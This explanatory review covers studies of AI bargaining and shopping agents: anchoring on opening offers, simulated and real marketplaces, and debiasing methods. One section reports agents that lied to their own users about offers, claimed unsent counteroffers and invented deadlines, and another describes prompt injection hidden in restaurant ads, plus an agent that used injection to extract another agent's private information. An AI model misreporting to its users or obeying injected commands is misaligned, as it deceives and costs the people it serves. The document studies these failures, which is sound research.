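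Two reasoning models, tested only as buyers, were usually swayed less by high opening offers. Without a warning, a high opening offer raised the price OpenAI's o1 paid by about as much as it did for GPT-4o. With a warning, it raised o1's price by about 14% of the gap between the targets, compared with 22% for GPT-4o. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 even without a warning, and lost nothing on average with one.

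Takenami and colleagues used adjectives in the prompt to give each agent a random profile on the Big Five personality traits. None of the traits was significantly related to how much a buyer lost to a high opening offer, and all the correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. Research on people has produced conflicting results about whether personality affects how much an opening offer sways them.

### A $30 difference in the asking price

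Fixing the opening price is a cleaner test than telling the seller how to behave. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) set the seller's first price for a camera at $550 in one market and $520 in another. In a third market, the buyer made the first offer. The last column of the table gives the anchoring index for the first two markets.

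| Average price paid | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 | 0.18 |

All three buyers paid more after the higher opening. Two paid least when they spoke first, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more when it did than in either of the other markets. These averages come without margins of error, so the $5.40 difference behind Flash's index could easily be due to chance. The models are also old. The same test had already appeared in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025).

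Making the first offer mattered much less in a larger and more recent study. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts, with each model playing both sides. In the main experiment's 2,160 negotiations, buyers took 54.1% of the total gain when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did. One likely reason is that both sides knew the product's cost and retail price. The camera buyers had no such figures for the seller, so the opening price had more influence.

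### A house that people bought for $230,000

The house in the first example comes from an experiment on people. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with four small OpenAI models. The asking price was $240,000, and the limits were $225,000 and $235,000. Each model bargained with itself 100 times in ordinary language. In another version, the two sides exchanged only numbers.

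| Median agreed price | Ordinary language | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

People's median price was exactly the midpoint between the two sides' limits, perhaps simply because they agreed on the market value. The description of the house lists three recent sales nearby, all at between $124 and $125 per square foot, and at that rate this 1,846-square-foot house is worth about $230,000. Shah and colleagues read the median price as a sign that people balance the interests of both sides, but neither side knew the other's limit, so nobody could have calculated the midpoint.

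Shah and colleagues also criticise the models' buyers for opening at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and call this a failure to assert value. That criticism is hard to accept, because a buyer wants a low price and the seller could not have agreed to a lower one. In a follow-up experiment, the prompts gave the buyer a target price of $225,000, so there it was only following instructions.

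The comparison with people's opening offers is unreliable too, because Shah and colleagues define an "anchor" in one place as the first offer and in another as the centre of a curve fitted to all of one side's offers. The human buyers' median anchor was $230,500, which is very unlikely to be a typical opening bid because it is more than the median price they paid.

Other work supports opening low as a strategy for buyers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer that learned through training to open aggressively low and concede in small steps. In one example, it had a budget of $56 and paid $30 for an item that had cost the seller $23.24. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that after a change to how buyers reasoned before replying, their opening offers fell by 3.74%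 of the list price and the prices they agreed on fell by 1.95%.

In the house experiment, the sellers bargained badly. Three of the four models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. At $225,000, the buyer takes the whole $10,000 and the seller gains nothing. Because each model negotiated only against itself, the results don't show whether the buyers were skilled or just had easy opponents.

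### When the first price predicts the last

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested whether anchoring persists in stronger models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 games against themselves. The seller, which always opened, had a random limit between 20 and 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer's limit was between 60 and 80. To compare games, the researchers rescaled every price to its position in the bargaining zone:

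position = (price − seller's limit) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

The position of the opening offer strongly predicted the position of the agreed price, with rank correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues take this as evidence of strong anchoring.

The rescaling makes that conclusion unreliable. Suppose the seller always opened at 50 and the price always came out at 45, whatever the limits. Neither number would ever change, so changes in the opening couldn't be affecting the price. But with limits of 20 and 60, the rescaled positions of the opening and the price would be 0.75 and 0.63, and with limits of 40 and 80 they would be 0.25 and 0.13. Over the whole range of limits, the rank correlation would be about 0.95, only because both positions depend on the same two limits. Something like this is plausible, because Ríos and colleagues found that sellers'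 openings clustered on round numbers, especially 50, even when their limits differed. The correlations are therefore compatible with strong anchoring but can't establish it.

Liang and Xu found a different source of misleading correlations. Their buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand for the product would average 80 units or 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. When the buyer opened, its opening terms predicted the final ones closely across all negotiations, but less closely among buyers facing the same demand:

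| Correlation between opening and final terms | All buyers | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Payment | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Buyers with high demand opened at about 78 units on average, and those with low demand at about 42. Both groups then bought roughly what they could sell. Most of the 0.91 therefore reflects real information about demand, which shaped both the first and last offers.

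The correlations for payment held up better, but they still pool nine models and four patience settings, which set how much value a deal lost with each round of delay. A buyer that loses less by waiting may both open lower and hold out longer, so its low opening could predict a low payment without causing it.

### What a first offer can tell a sensible buyer

Even when the opening offer changes the price, the buyer may be reasoning well. In an invented example, an item is worth $110 to a buyer, and the lowest price the seller will accept is equally likely to be $50 or $80. A seller with the $80 limit always opens at $95. A seller with the $50 limit opens at $95 half the time and at $75 otherwise. The buyer can then make one final offer, either $55, which only a seller with the $50 limit would accept, or $85, which any seller would accept.

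After an opening of $75, the limit must be $50, so the buyer should offer $55. After $95, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the higher limit at two thirds, and the average gains are

offer of $55: ⅓ × (110 − 55) ≈ $18

offer of $85: 110 − 85 = $25

so the buyer should offer $85. The opening rose by $20 and the best reply by $30. This buyer makes no mistake at all, yet its anchoring index is 1.5, three times the highest in the camera test.

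An opening offer can also carry information about the item. The seller of a used camera knows how well it works, so a high price may be a sign of good condition. Telling the buyer exactly what the item is worth to it, as Ríos and colleagues did, rules out this second kind of information but not the first.

Neither the study by Takenami and colleagues nor the camera test by Oh and colleagues rules out sensible inference as an explanation. Oh and colleagues chose the opening price, so a higher cost to the seller can't explain the higher price. But as with the coin toss in the credit-limit example, the buyer had no information about how the price was set, and it might reasonably have inferred a higher limit from an opening price of $550 than from one of $520.

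One remedy is to tell an agent the other side's limit, so that an offer can't reveal it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) did this in *Used Car Salesbots?*, using negotiations over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. In each round both sides named a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Agents that weren't told the other side's limit knew only the range it came from. The table shows the buyer's share of the possible gain, from 80 negotiations in each cell.

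| Buyer's share of the possible gain | Both know both limits | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

When both sides knew each other's price limits, the models settled close to an even split. When only one side knew both limits, the less-informed side did better in all five models, the opposite of what game theory predicts. In about two thirds of these negotiations, the less-informed agent opened with a price the other side could not accept. The better-informed agent then conceded more than it did when both sides had full information.

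This is better evidence of undue influence than the camera test, because an informed seller learns nothing about the buyer's limit from a low bid. It isn't decisive, because a very low bid may still show that the buyer is stubborn, and conceding can be wiser than ending all six rounds without a deal. The informed agents also opened a little more softly before they had seen any bid, so part of their loss wasn't a response to the other side's opening. Messages also contributed to the uninformed buyer's advantage, which fell by about half when Miceli-Barone and colleagues let GPT-5.2 exchange only prices. The uninformed seller's advantage barely changed.

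Another approach is to check whether an agent neglects what it knows about its own side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents bargained over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery and warranty. Each agent was given random weights for how much each term mattered to it. A buyer with a heavy weight on price should push for a low price and give way on delivery, while one with a light weight should do the reverse. The final agreements followed the first price that either side proposed much more closely than they followed the agents' weights. A buyer can't learn how much it cares about price from the seller's opening, so the objection that opening offers carry useful information has less force here. However, the first price wasn't randomly assigned, so this is still a correlation.

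Random openings would deal with that. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close by replacing the second model with a computer program. The program's behaviour depends on a randomly drawn stance, from conciliatory to aggressive, as well as on its limit, so a harsh opening is weaker evidence of a tough limit. Because the researchers wrote the program, they can also calculate exactly what Bayes' rule implies about the limit after each offer. They used this to find out why 13 models got worse deals than they could have, not to measure anchoring, but the same calculation would show how far an opening offer ought to move a buyer. Any further movement would be a bias.

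The most direct test would be to tell the buyer the seller's limit and draw the opening price at random. None of these studies did both.

### Where the models don't bargain like people

Much as in studies of people, high opening offers swayed the models, a warning helped only to a limited extent, and buyers who overpaid were satisfied. Other results don't look like copied human habits. For example, model sellers gave away their lowest price, while people in the same house negotiation held out for $230,000.

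Oh and colleagues describe another case, in which a GPT-4o mini buyer offered $480, cut its offer to $475 and then $450, and finally returned to $480 and agreed. Human bargainers rarely reverse their concessions like this, because it suggests they don't mean what they offer.

The models in the house experiment were also strangely insensitive to bargaining power. In the follow-up, Shah and colleagues told some sellers that demand was high and they could wait, and others that there was a recession and they had to sell. With the house details included, three of the four models settled at the same median price in both situations: $232,500 for GPT-4.1 mini, $235,000 for GPT-4.1 nano and $225,000 for GPT-4o mini. The fourth, o4-mini, sold for $226,300 when the seller could wait and $235,000 when it had to sell.

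Liang and Xu's models responded to bargaining power, but more weakly than in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side does the best it can given what it infers from the other's offers. When delay costs the buyer far more than the seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13% of the gain, but the models' buyers got 40%. With the costs reversed, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 91%, but the models' buyers got 71%. People often favour equal splits too, so the models' tendency towards them may well come from human ideas of fairness.

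The differences between suppliers are harder to trace to any shared human bias. When each model bargained with itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave the buyer 91%. These gaps are far larger than the effect of who made the first offer, so a company that considered only opening offers could miss a bigger risk in its choice of model.

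Some agents also agreed to contracts that lost them money, despite instructions to reject such deals. At least one side made an expected loss in 36% of GPT-4o mini's contracts and 20% of Qwen2.5 14B's, compared with at most 3% for each of the seven reasoning models. These are clear errors, because no information from the other side could justify such a contract, but they may not involve anchoring. In one case, a buyer itself proposed paying $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161, and said this left a small profit.

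## What happens when AI agents trade in markets for people?

An agent that shops or sells for someone usually has many possible trading partners. It has to find them, decide which to contact, compare their offers and judge when to stop looking. It can lose its user's money at any of these steps, and only some of the losses are related to human-like bias. Researchers first studied such markets in simulations, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since tried them with goods that people actually owned.

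### Paying whoever answers first

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which customers' agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor. The agents searched a directory, asked the businesses' agents about prices and amenities, and paid for one of the proposals they received. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included every item and amenity requested, so the customer's gain was

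gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if everything matches and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a matching order at $22 gains the customer $18. An order at $18 from a restaurant without the outdoor seating she asked for loses her the whole $18.

The agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. Position in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses swapped places in the list, the stronger models chose each position about equally often, though the small Qwen3-4B chose the third position more than half the time.

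Bansal and colleagues describe the models as "anchoring" on the first proposal, but they explain the behaviour as satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option without comparing it with others. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* page calls it "speed bias", which fits better. In anchoring, the first price influences a later estimate, and an agent that stops at the first proposal never makes one.

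The anchoring index doesn't distinguish anchoring from a habit of accepting the first offer. Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal. The second and third charge $18, while the first charges $20 in one version of the test and $24 in another. An agent that always buys from whoever answers first will pay $20 and then $24. Its index will be 4 ÷ 4, or 1, which looks like extreme anchoring even though the first price hasn't affected its judgement of the other meals. To detect anchoring, an experimenter would have to make the agent wait for all three proposals, then check whether a higher first price makes it willing to pay more for one of the others.

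Taking the first offer isn't always a mistake either. If the proposals are identical, waiting gains nothing. If each restaurant is equally likely to charge $16, $20 or $24, an agent with a $20 offer that waits for two more has a chance of

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9

of finding a $16 one, which saves $2.22 on average. Waiting saves $5.78 on average if the first offer is $24, and nothing if it is $16. A sensible agent should therefore stop less readily at $24 than at $16. The overall share of first proposals accepted doesn't show whether the agents did.

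Other results from the simulation suggest that hasty choices did leave customers worse off. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that with more results, agents start more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accept an early proposal from one of them. They didn't test this explanation separately, and a long list may also make a model more prone to errors.

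All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same test on their 2026 successors. Order still seems to matter in related tasks. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an AI shopper will pay for a product with a given marketing cue, reports a strong primacy bias, a preference for whichever option comes first. It also found that the AI shoppers' responses to the cues were selective and didn't simply copy people's. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, requires each model to pass a check for first-proposal bias before it measures anything else, because the choices of an agent that always takes the first offer don't show whether it has preferences about price, quality or brand.

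*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports behavior closer to anchoring on a number. Agents posted offers to buy and to sell, and the first offer varied widely between runs. Later agents on the same side had to improve on that offer, so it would have affected their offers even without anchoring. But agents on the opposite side also made their first offers close to it.

Part of that influence is sensible. A seller who sees a bid of $40 shouldn't ask for less, because it can sell for $40 immediately. The bid is also the seller's first evidence of what buyers will pay, which makes bias hard to isolate, as in two-party bargaining. Showing sellers an expired bid from an unrelated market would remove both explanations, so any remaining influence would be a bias.

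### 186 deals among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings rather than imaginary restaurants. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and could not consult the employees while doing so.

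Four runs of the market took place in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one run, which used Opus for every agent, was binding. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, in person afterward.

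| Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku | Estimate | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | yes |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | not quite |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | no |

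An Opus seller's gain was about 13% of the average price, which was $20.05. Because the models were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the model mattered. However, only completed deals have prices, and Opus may have found more eager buyers rather than bargained harder with the same ones.

Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items, having a Haiku buyer added only $2.45 to the price, so more than half of the raw difference probably comes from the two groups buying different items.

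Participants with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Agents in the simulated negotiations were similarly content after overpaying. But the evidence that participants noticed nothing is weak. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results. In a group that small, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant at the usual level.

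### Six dollars more, after asking for 26

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. The aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, and their asking prices in the interviews had also been about $26 higher. The ratio of these differences is 0.23, which would be within the range that people show if it were a valid anchoring index.

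That calculation would be wrong, mainly because the owners chose their own asking prices and were selling different things. Suppose a lamp worth $17 has an asking price of $20, a jacket worth $23 has an asking price of $46, and buyers ignore both asking prices and pay what each item is worth:

(23 − 17) ÷ (46 − 20) = 6 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.23

This gives the same index with no anchoring at all.

The asking price in an interview also wasn't necessarily the price buyers saw, because the agent decided what to post. In one run, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Dividing the $30 difference in sale price by the $20 difference in listing price gives 1.5, but this isn't an anchoring index either, because the model and the competition for the stone also changed.

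Anthropic could have used the four parallel runs for a proper test by keeping the model the same and randomly raising or lowering each item's opening price from run to run. Even then, any effect might have come from sensible inference from the opening price, as it might have in the two-party simulations.

In one sale in an all-Opus run, the seller's agent suggested $75 for a folding bike that needed repairs, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. This custom alone can make the opening price affect the final one. If agents always split the difference, each extra $10 on the asking price adds $5 to the final price, unless the buyer lowers its own offer in response. Splitting the difference is a common human habit, and a seller who knows that the other agent has it can exploit it.

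Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, telling agents to be aggressive had no clear effect on what sellers received. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, either. This probably wasn't because the agents ignored their instructions. For example, one employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every listing.

### A reading list from a five-minute chat

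Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested the same idea with tighter controls. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and had an agent swap the book on a trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agent understood their taste.

The agent's ranking of ten books put the user's preferred book first in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27, where guessing would get 22 or 23 right. This may be surprisingly good for such a short conversation, as Anthropic says, but in about two pairs in five the agent would have bargained for the book its user wanted less. Better haggling would not correct this, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to missing information about the participants rather than to poor trading.

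The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report, adds that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better than others. This is compatible with the null result from Project Deal, which had too few people (69) to detect a slight advantage.

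Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted lower-ranked books so that every agent could bring one home. These concessions served a goal the participants shared, because the event was meant for everyone to leave with a book they would enjoy, though on a strict reading the agents failed their users. This behavior can be explained without a bias, and human representatives face a similar question. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while still aiming for a fair outcome.

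### Budgets that no deal could satisfy

A user's spending limit leaves less room for interpretation than a user's taste. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets. For an invented product with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, they would be:

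| Budget | Amount | Prices within both sides' limits |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of retail | $1,200 | $700 to $1,200 |
| Retail | $1,000 | $700 to $1,000 |
| Midway between retail and wholesale | $850 | $700 to $850 |
| Wholesale | $700 | exactly $700 |
| 80% of wholesale | $560 | none |

Both agents had instructions to reject any deal outside their limits. In the last row, every possible deal breaks either the buyer's budget or the seller's floor, so the only correct outcome is no deal. But some buyer agents spent more than their users had, and some sellers sold below cost. These are clear errors, like the loss-making supply contracts in the two-party simulations. Some buyers also paid more than the retail price, which was in their prompt, and in some negotiations the agents kept repeating themselves without reaching agreement.

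Another finding looks more like anchoring. Buyer agents with large budgets settled sooner and won smaller discounts on the same products, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. A budget should only limit what a buyer can pay, but a larger one seems to have raised the price.

However, the budget limit itself explains some of the difference. A buyer with $850 can't agree to $950, so its successful deals will tend to be cheaper. Comparing budgets of $1,200 and $1,000 is more informative, because neither rules out a price that a sensible buyer would pay. If the buyer with $1,200 still pays more, an irrelevant number has affected the result. Even that might not be anchoring, because an agent could take a generous budget as a hint that its user cares more about getting the product than about saving money.

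As in Project Deal, the stronger models got better prices. Within the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger models did better as both buyers and sellers. But the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling, but by 14.9 points across sellers when it was buying. In Project Deal, a stronger model helped buyers and sellers about equally. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhu and colleagues told only the seller the wholesale cost, so a capable seller had more information to use.

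### With the user in the conversation

Anthropic's participants couldn't step in once trading had begun. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users can step in, using 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In the main condition, one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who discussed the task with the agent beforehand, answered its questions along the way and had to approve the deal. In the comparison condition, the agent had only a written description of the user's preferences. Two other conditions limited how much the user contributed.

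| | No user | User gives only neutral replies | User contributes only at the start | User contributes throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in payout | (baseline) | −0.3% | +7.0% | +13.7% |
| Agents that misled or pressured their own user | (impossible) | 8.6% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Agents that misbehaved towards the other side | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Agents with an active user opened more aggressively on average, conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. Human representatives also bargain differently when the people they represent are involved, so this may be another pattern that the models share with people. It isn't a cognitive bias, though, because it got the user a better result. A user who answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing, so the benefit depended on what the user contributed.

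Agents falsely reported the other side's offers to their users, claimed to have sent counteroffers that they hadn't sent, and invented deadlines. They also turned flexible wishes into fixed demands in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% when there was no user. One agent told the other side that a target was "non-negotiable" after its user had called it flexible and warned against inventing a stricter limit. This misconduct had practically no correlation with payout, so it can't be defended as shrewd bargaining.

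Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its own user in 50% of negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Longer conversations explain only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the cause, and that real users may affect agents differently from simulated ones.

### Which losses come from human-like bias

Bansal and colleagues made the clearest attempt to exploit human weaknesses in these markets. They let one business advertise with fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competing restaurants. The warnings were meant to trigger loss aversion. Other versions used prompt injection, which hides a command in the advertisement, such as to choose this restaurant whatever the alternatives.

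Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt at manipulation. Fake awards and reviews won extra business from two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, much as they might from people. But an agent that believes a restaurant has won an award has reason to prefer it, so gullibility explains these results as well as a human-like bias does. Prompt injection, which often captured every payment from the weaker models, has no close human counterpart, because people don't feel obliged to eat at a restaurant when a menu orders them to. 凤凰网 reports that an agent also used prompt injection outside such advertising experiments, to try to make another agent reveal private information in one of more than 180,000 negotiations run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School.

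Sorting the losses by cause shows which remedy has a chance of working:

| Loss to the user | Most likely cause | Would a stronger model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying whoever answers first | stopping the search too early | not by itself: leading models of 2025 did it too |
| A price that follows the opening offer | anchoring, sensible inference or splitting the difference | unknown in markets |
| Worse prices with Haiku than with Opus | weaker capability | yes |
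| Getting the wrong book | missing information about the user | only if it asks better questions |
| Spending over the budget | failure to follow instructions or handle numbers | probably |
| False reports to the user | unreliable or dishonest communication | often, but the cause is unknown |
| Falling for fake reviews or hidden commands | gullibility, and confusing text with instructions | yes, in the models tested |

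Only the first two rows are good candidates for human-like bias, and neither is certain. People also settle for the first acceptable option, but an agent may do so only because its software handles each message as it arrives. A marketplace could reduce that problem without changing any model by collecting proposals for a minute and delivering them together in random order. This would remove the reward for speed, though an agent with a primacy bias would still favour whichever proposal came first in that order.

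Anchoring may also explain part of the capability gap. Haiku may have paid more partly because opening prices swayed it more than they swayed Opus, and Project Deal's results don't rule that out. The cause matters less to someone choosing an agent than to a researcher, since Opus got the better price either way. It matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix Haiku, because a warning about opening prices won't help an agent that asks $40 for a ruby it could have sold for $65.

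## Do reasoning, instructions or human review remove the biases?

Besides warning a model about opening prices, a company can have it reason for longer, ask for the answer in another form, alter the model's internal activity or have an employee check the result. Any of these could stop a bias before it reaches a customer, or add a new one. Researchers have mostly tested them on short tasks, so a remedy that works in those tests could still fail on a loan file.

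### Paying for more thinking

Psychologists often blame biases on quick, intuitive judgement and expect slower deliberation to correct them. If models worked the same way, a bank could buy less bias by paying for more reasoning. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a plain version and a version with a trigger, such as an anchor, and the models answered by choosing from seven or eleven ordered options. Each model answered each version ten times, which gave a bias score:

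score = k × (average option with trigger − average option without) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the same direction as the human bias. On an eleven-option scale, a shift of two options in that direction scores 0.2.

Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The number of tokens used did not closely follow these limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437 tokens on average at the 1,024 limit and 620 at the 8,192 limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three positive limits, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared the scores with the number of tokens each model actually used.

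More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model. Biases were slightly larger in models that reasoned than in their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.03 on average, but chance could explain the difference. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, reasoning moved the average score slightly further from the human direction.

| Bias | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | human direction in all seven models |
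| Framing | −0.34 | opposite direction in all seven |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | opposite on average, but too uncertain to call |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | opposite on average, but too uncertain to call |
| Sticking with a failing project | −0.07 | opposite on average, but too uncertain to call |
| Availability bias | −0.04 | no clear effect |

The loss-aversion result is uncertain because scores varied widely across the five scenarios, with a 95% interval from −0.91 to +0.03. It also may not be an error. Kraishan points out that a model that picks the higher average payoff would get a negative score. The framing result is more likely to be an error, because a consistent model would score zero. An audit that tested only for the human version of the framing effect would miss it.

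Some triggers in the benchmark may also be good reasons for a model to change its answer. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same benchmark, reproduces a scenario in which a manager estimates how likely a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. The version with the trigger adds that another company has just launched a similar line successfully. That is evidence of demand, so a higher estimate is sensible. If Kraishan's 30 scenarios include others like it, some of the scores reflect good inference as well as bias.

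The experiment also provides little evidence about long reasoning, because no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. Reasoning models did better as buyers in the simulated negotiations, where high opening offers usually swayed them less. A buyer can use its reasoning to calculate what accepting an offer would cost, but there is nothing to calculate in a vague question about a project's prospects.

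Kraishan also added a line to the anchoring prompts telling the model to restate every number before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the original effect, and the reduction just missed statistical significance. On an eleven-option scale, the anchor moved the answer by about 1.6 options, and the extra line reduced that shift by 0.15. Kraishan tested the line only on those five scenarios, so its effect on other anchored decisions is unknown.

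### Five estimates instead of one

People can sometimes improve a guess by making several and averaging them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested a version of this for models. The model gives five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right, and a program calculates

final estimate = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₅y₅

where the weights sum to 1. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol judged the chance that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% directly, and its five estimates, from 0.5% to 5%, averaged 1.925%.

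The study registered 45 tests in advance, covering five model set-ups. Eleven showed an effect in a clear direction, but only one effect was clearly large enough to matter by the study's own threshold, and it made the answers worse. In that test, the model learned that an event had happened and then gave its probability, which should be close to 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 percentage points further from 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer. Averaging is risky near the top of a scale, because no estimate can go above 100% to balance those that are too low.

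Anchoring also changed in different directions across models. With a random number as the anchor, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in the small model Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. These are descriptive averages rather than confirmed effects. Still, a company that chose the format because it reduced anchoring in Qwen might have made anchoring five times as strong in gpt-oss.

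A follow-up experiment gave four other set-ups, with their built-in reasoning switched off, problems that have exact answers. Some required Bayes' rule. Others gave the success rates of two groups and asked for the overall rate, or gave the same facts as failure rates. In an invented example, 60% of people belong to a group with a 50% success rate and 40% to a group with a 40% success rate:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%

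The answer stays at 46% when the failure rates, 50% and 60%, are stated. The framing gap is the difference between a model's answers to the two versions.

| Percentage points | One answer | Arithmetic first | Five estimates | Five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on Bayes' rule problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on group problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Framing gap | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

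Asking for weights increased all three figures. The request must have changed the estimates themselves, because a plain average of the same five numbers gave almost the same results as the weighted one.

Having models work through the arithmetic first eliminated the framing gap, but only in problems that arithmetic can solve. An exploratory experiment in the same study showed that a similar instruction can easily fail. The researcher asked models to write a starting estimate, then the effect of the evidence, then a final estimate. These steps suit Bayes' rule, but the researcher also applied them to the group problems.

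| Percentage points, one answer → three steps | Error on Bayes' rule problems | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 24.1 → 16.7 | 21.9 → 11.4 |
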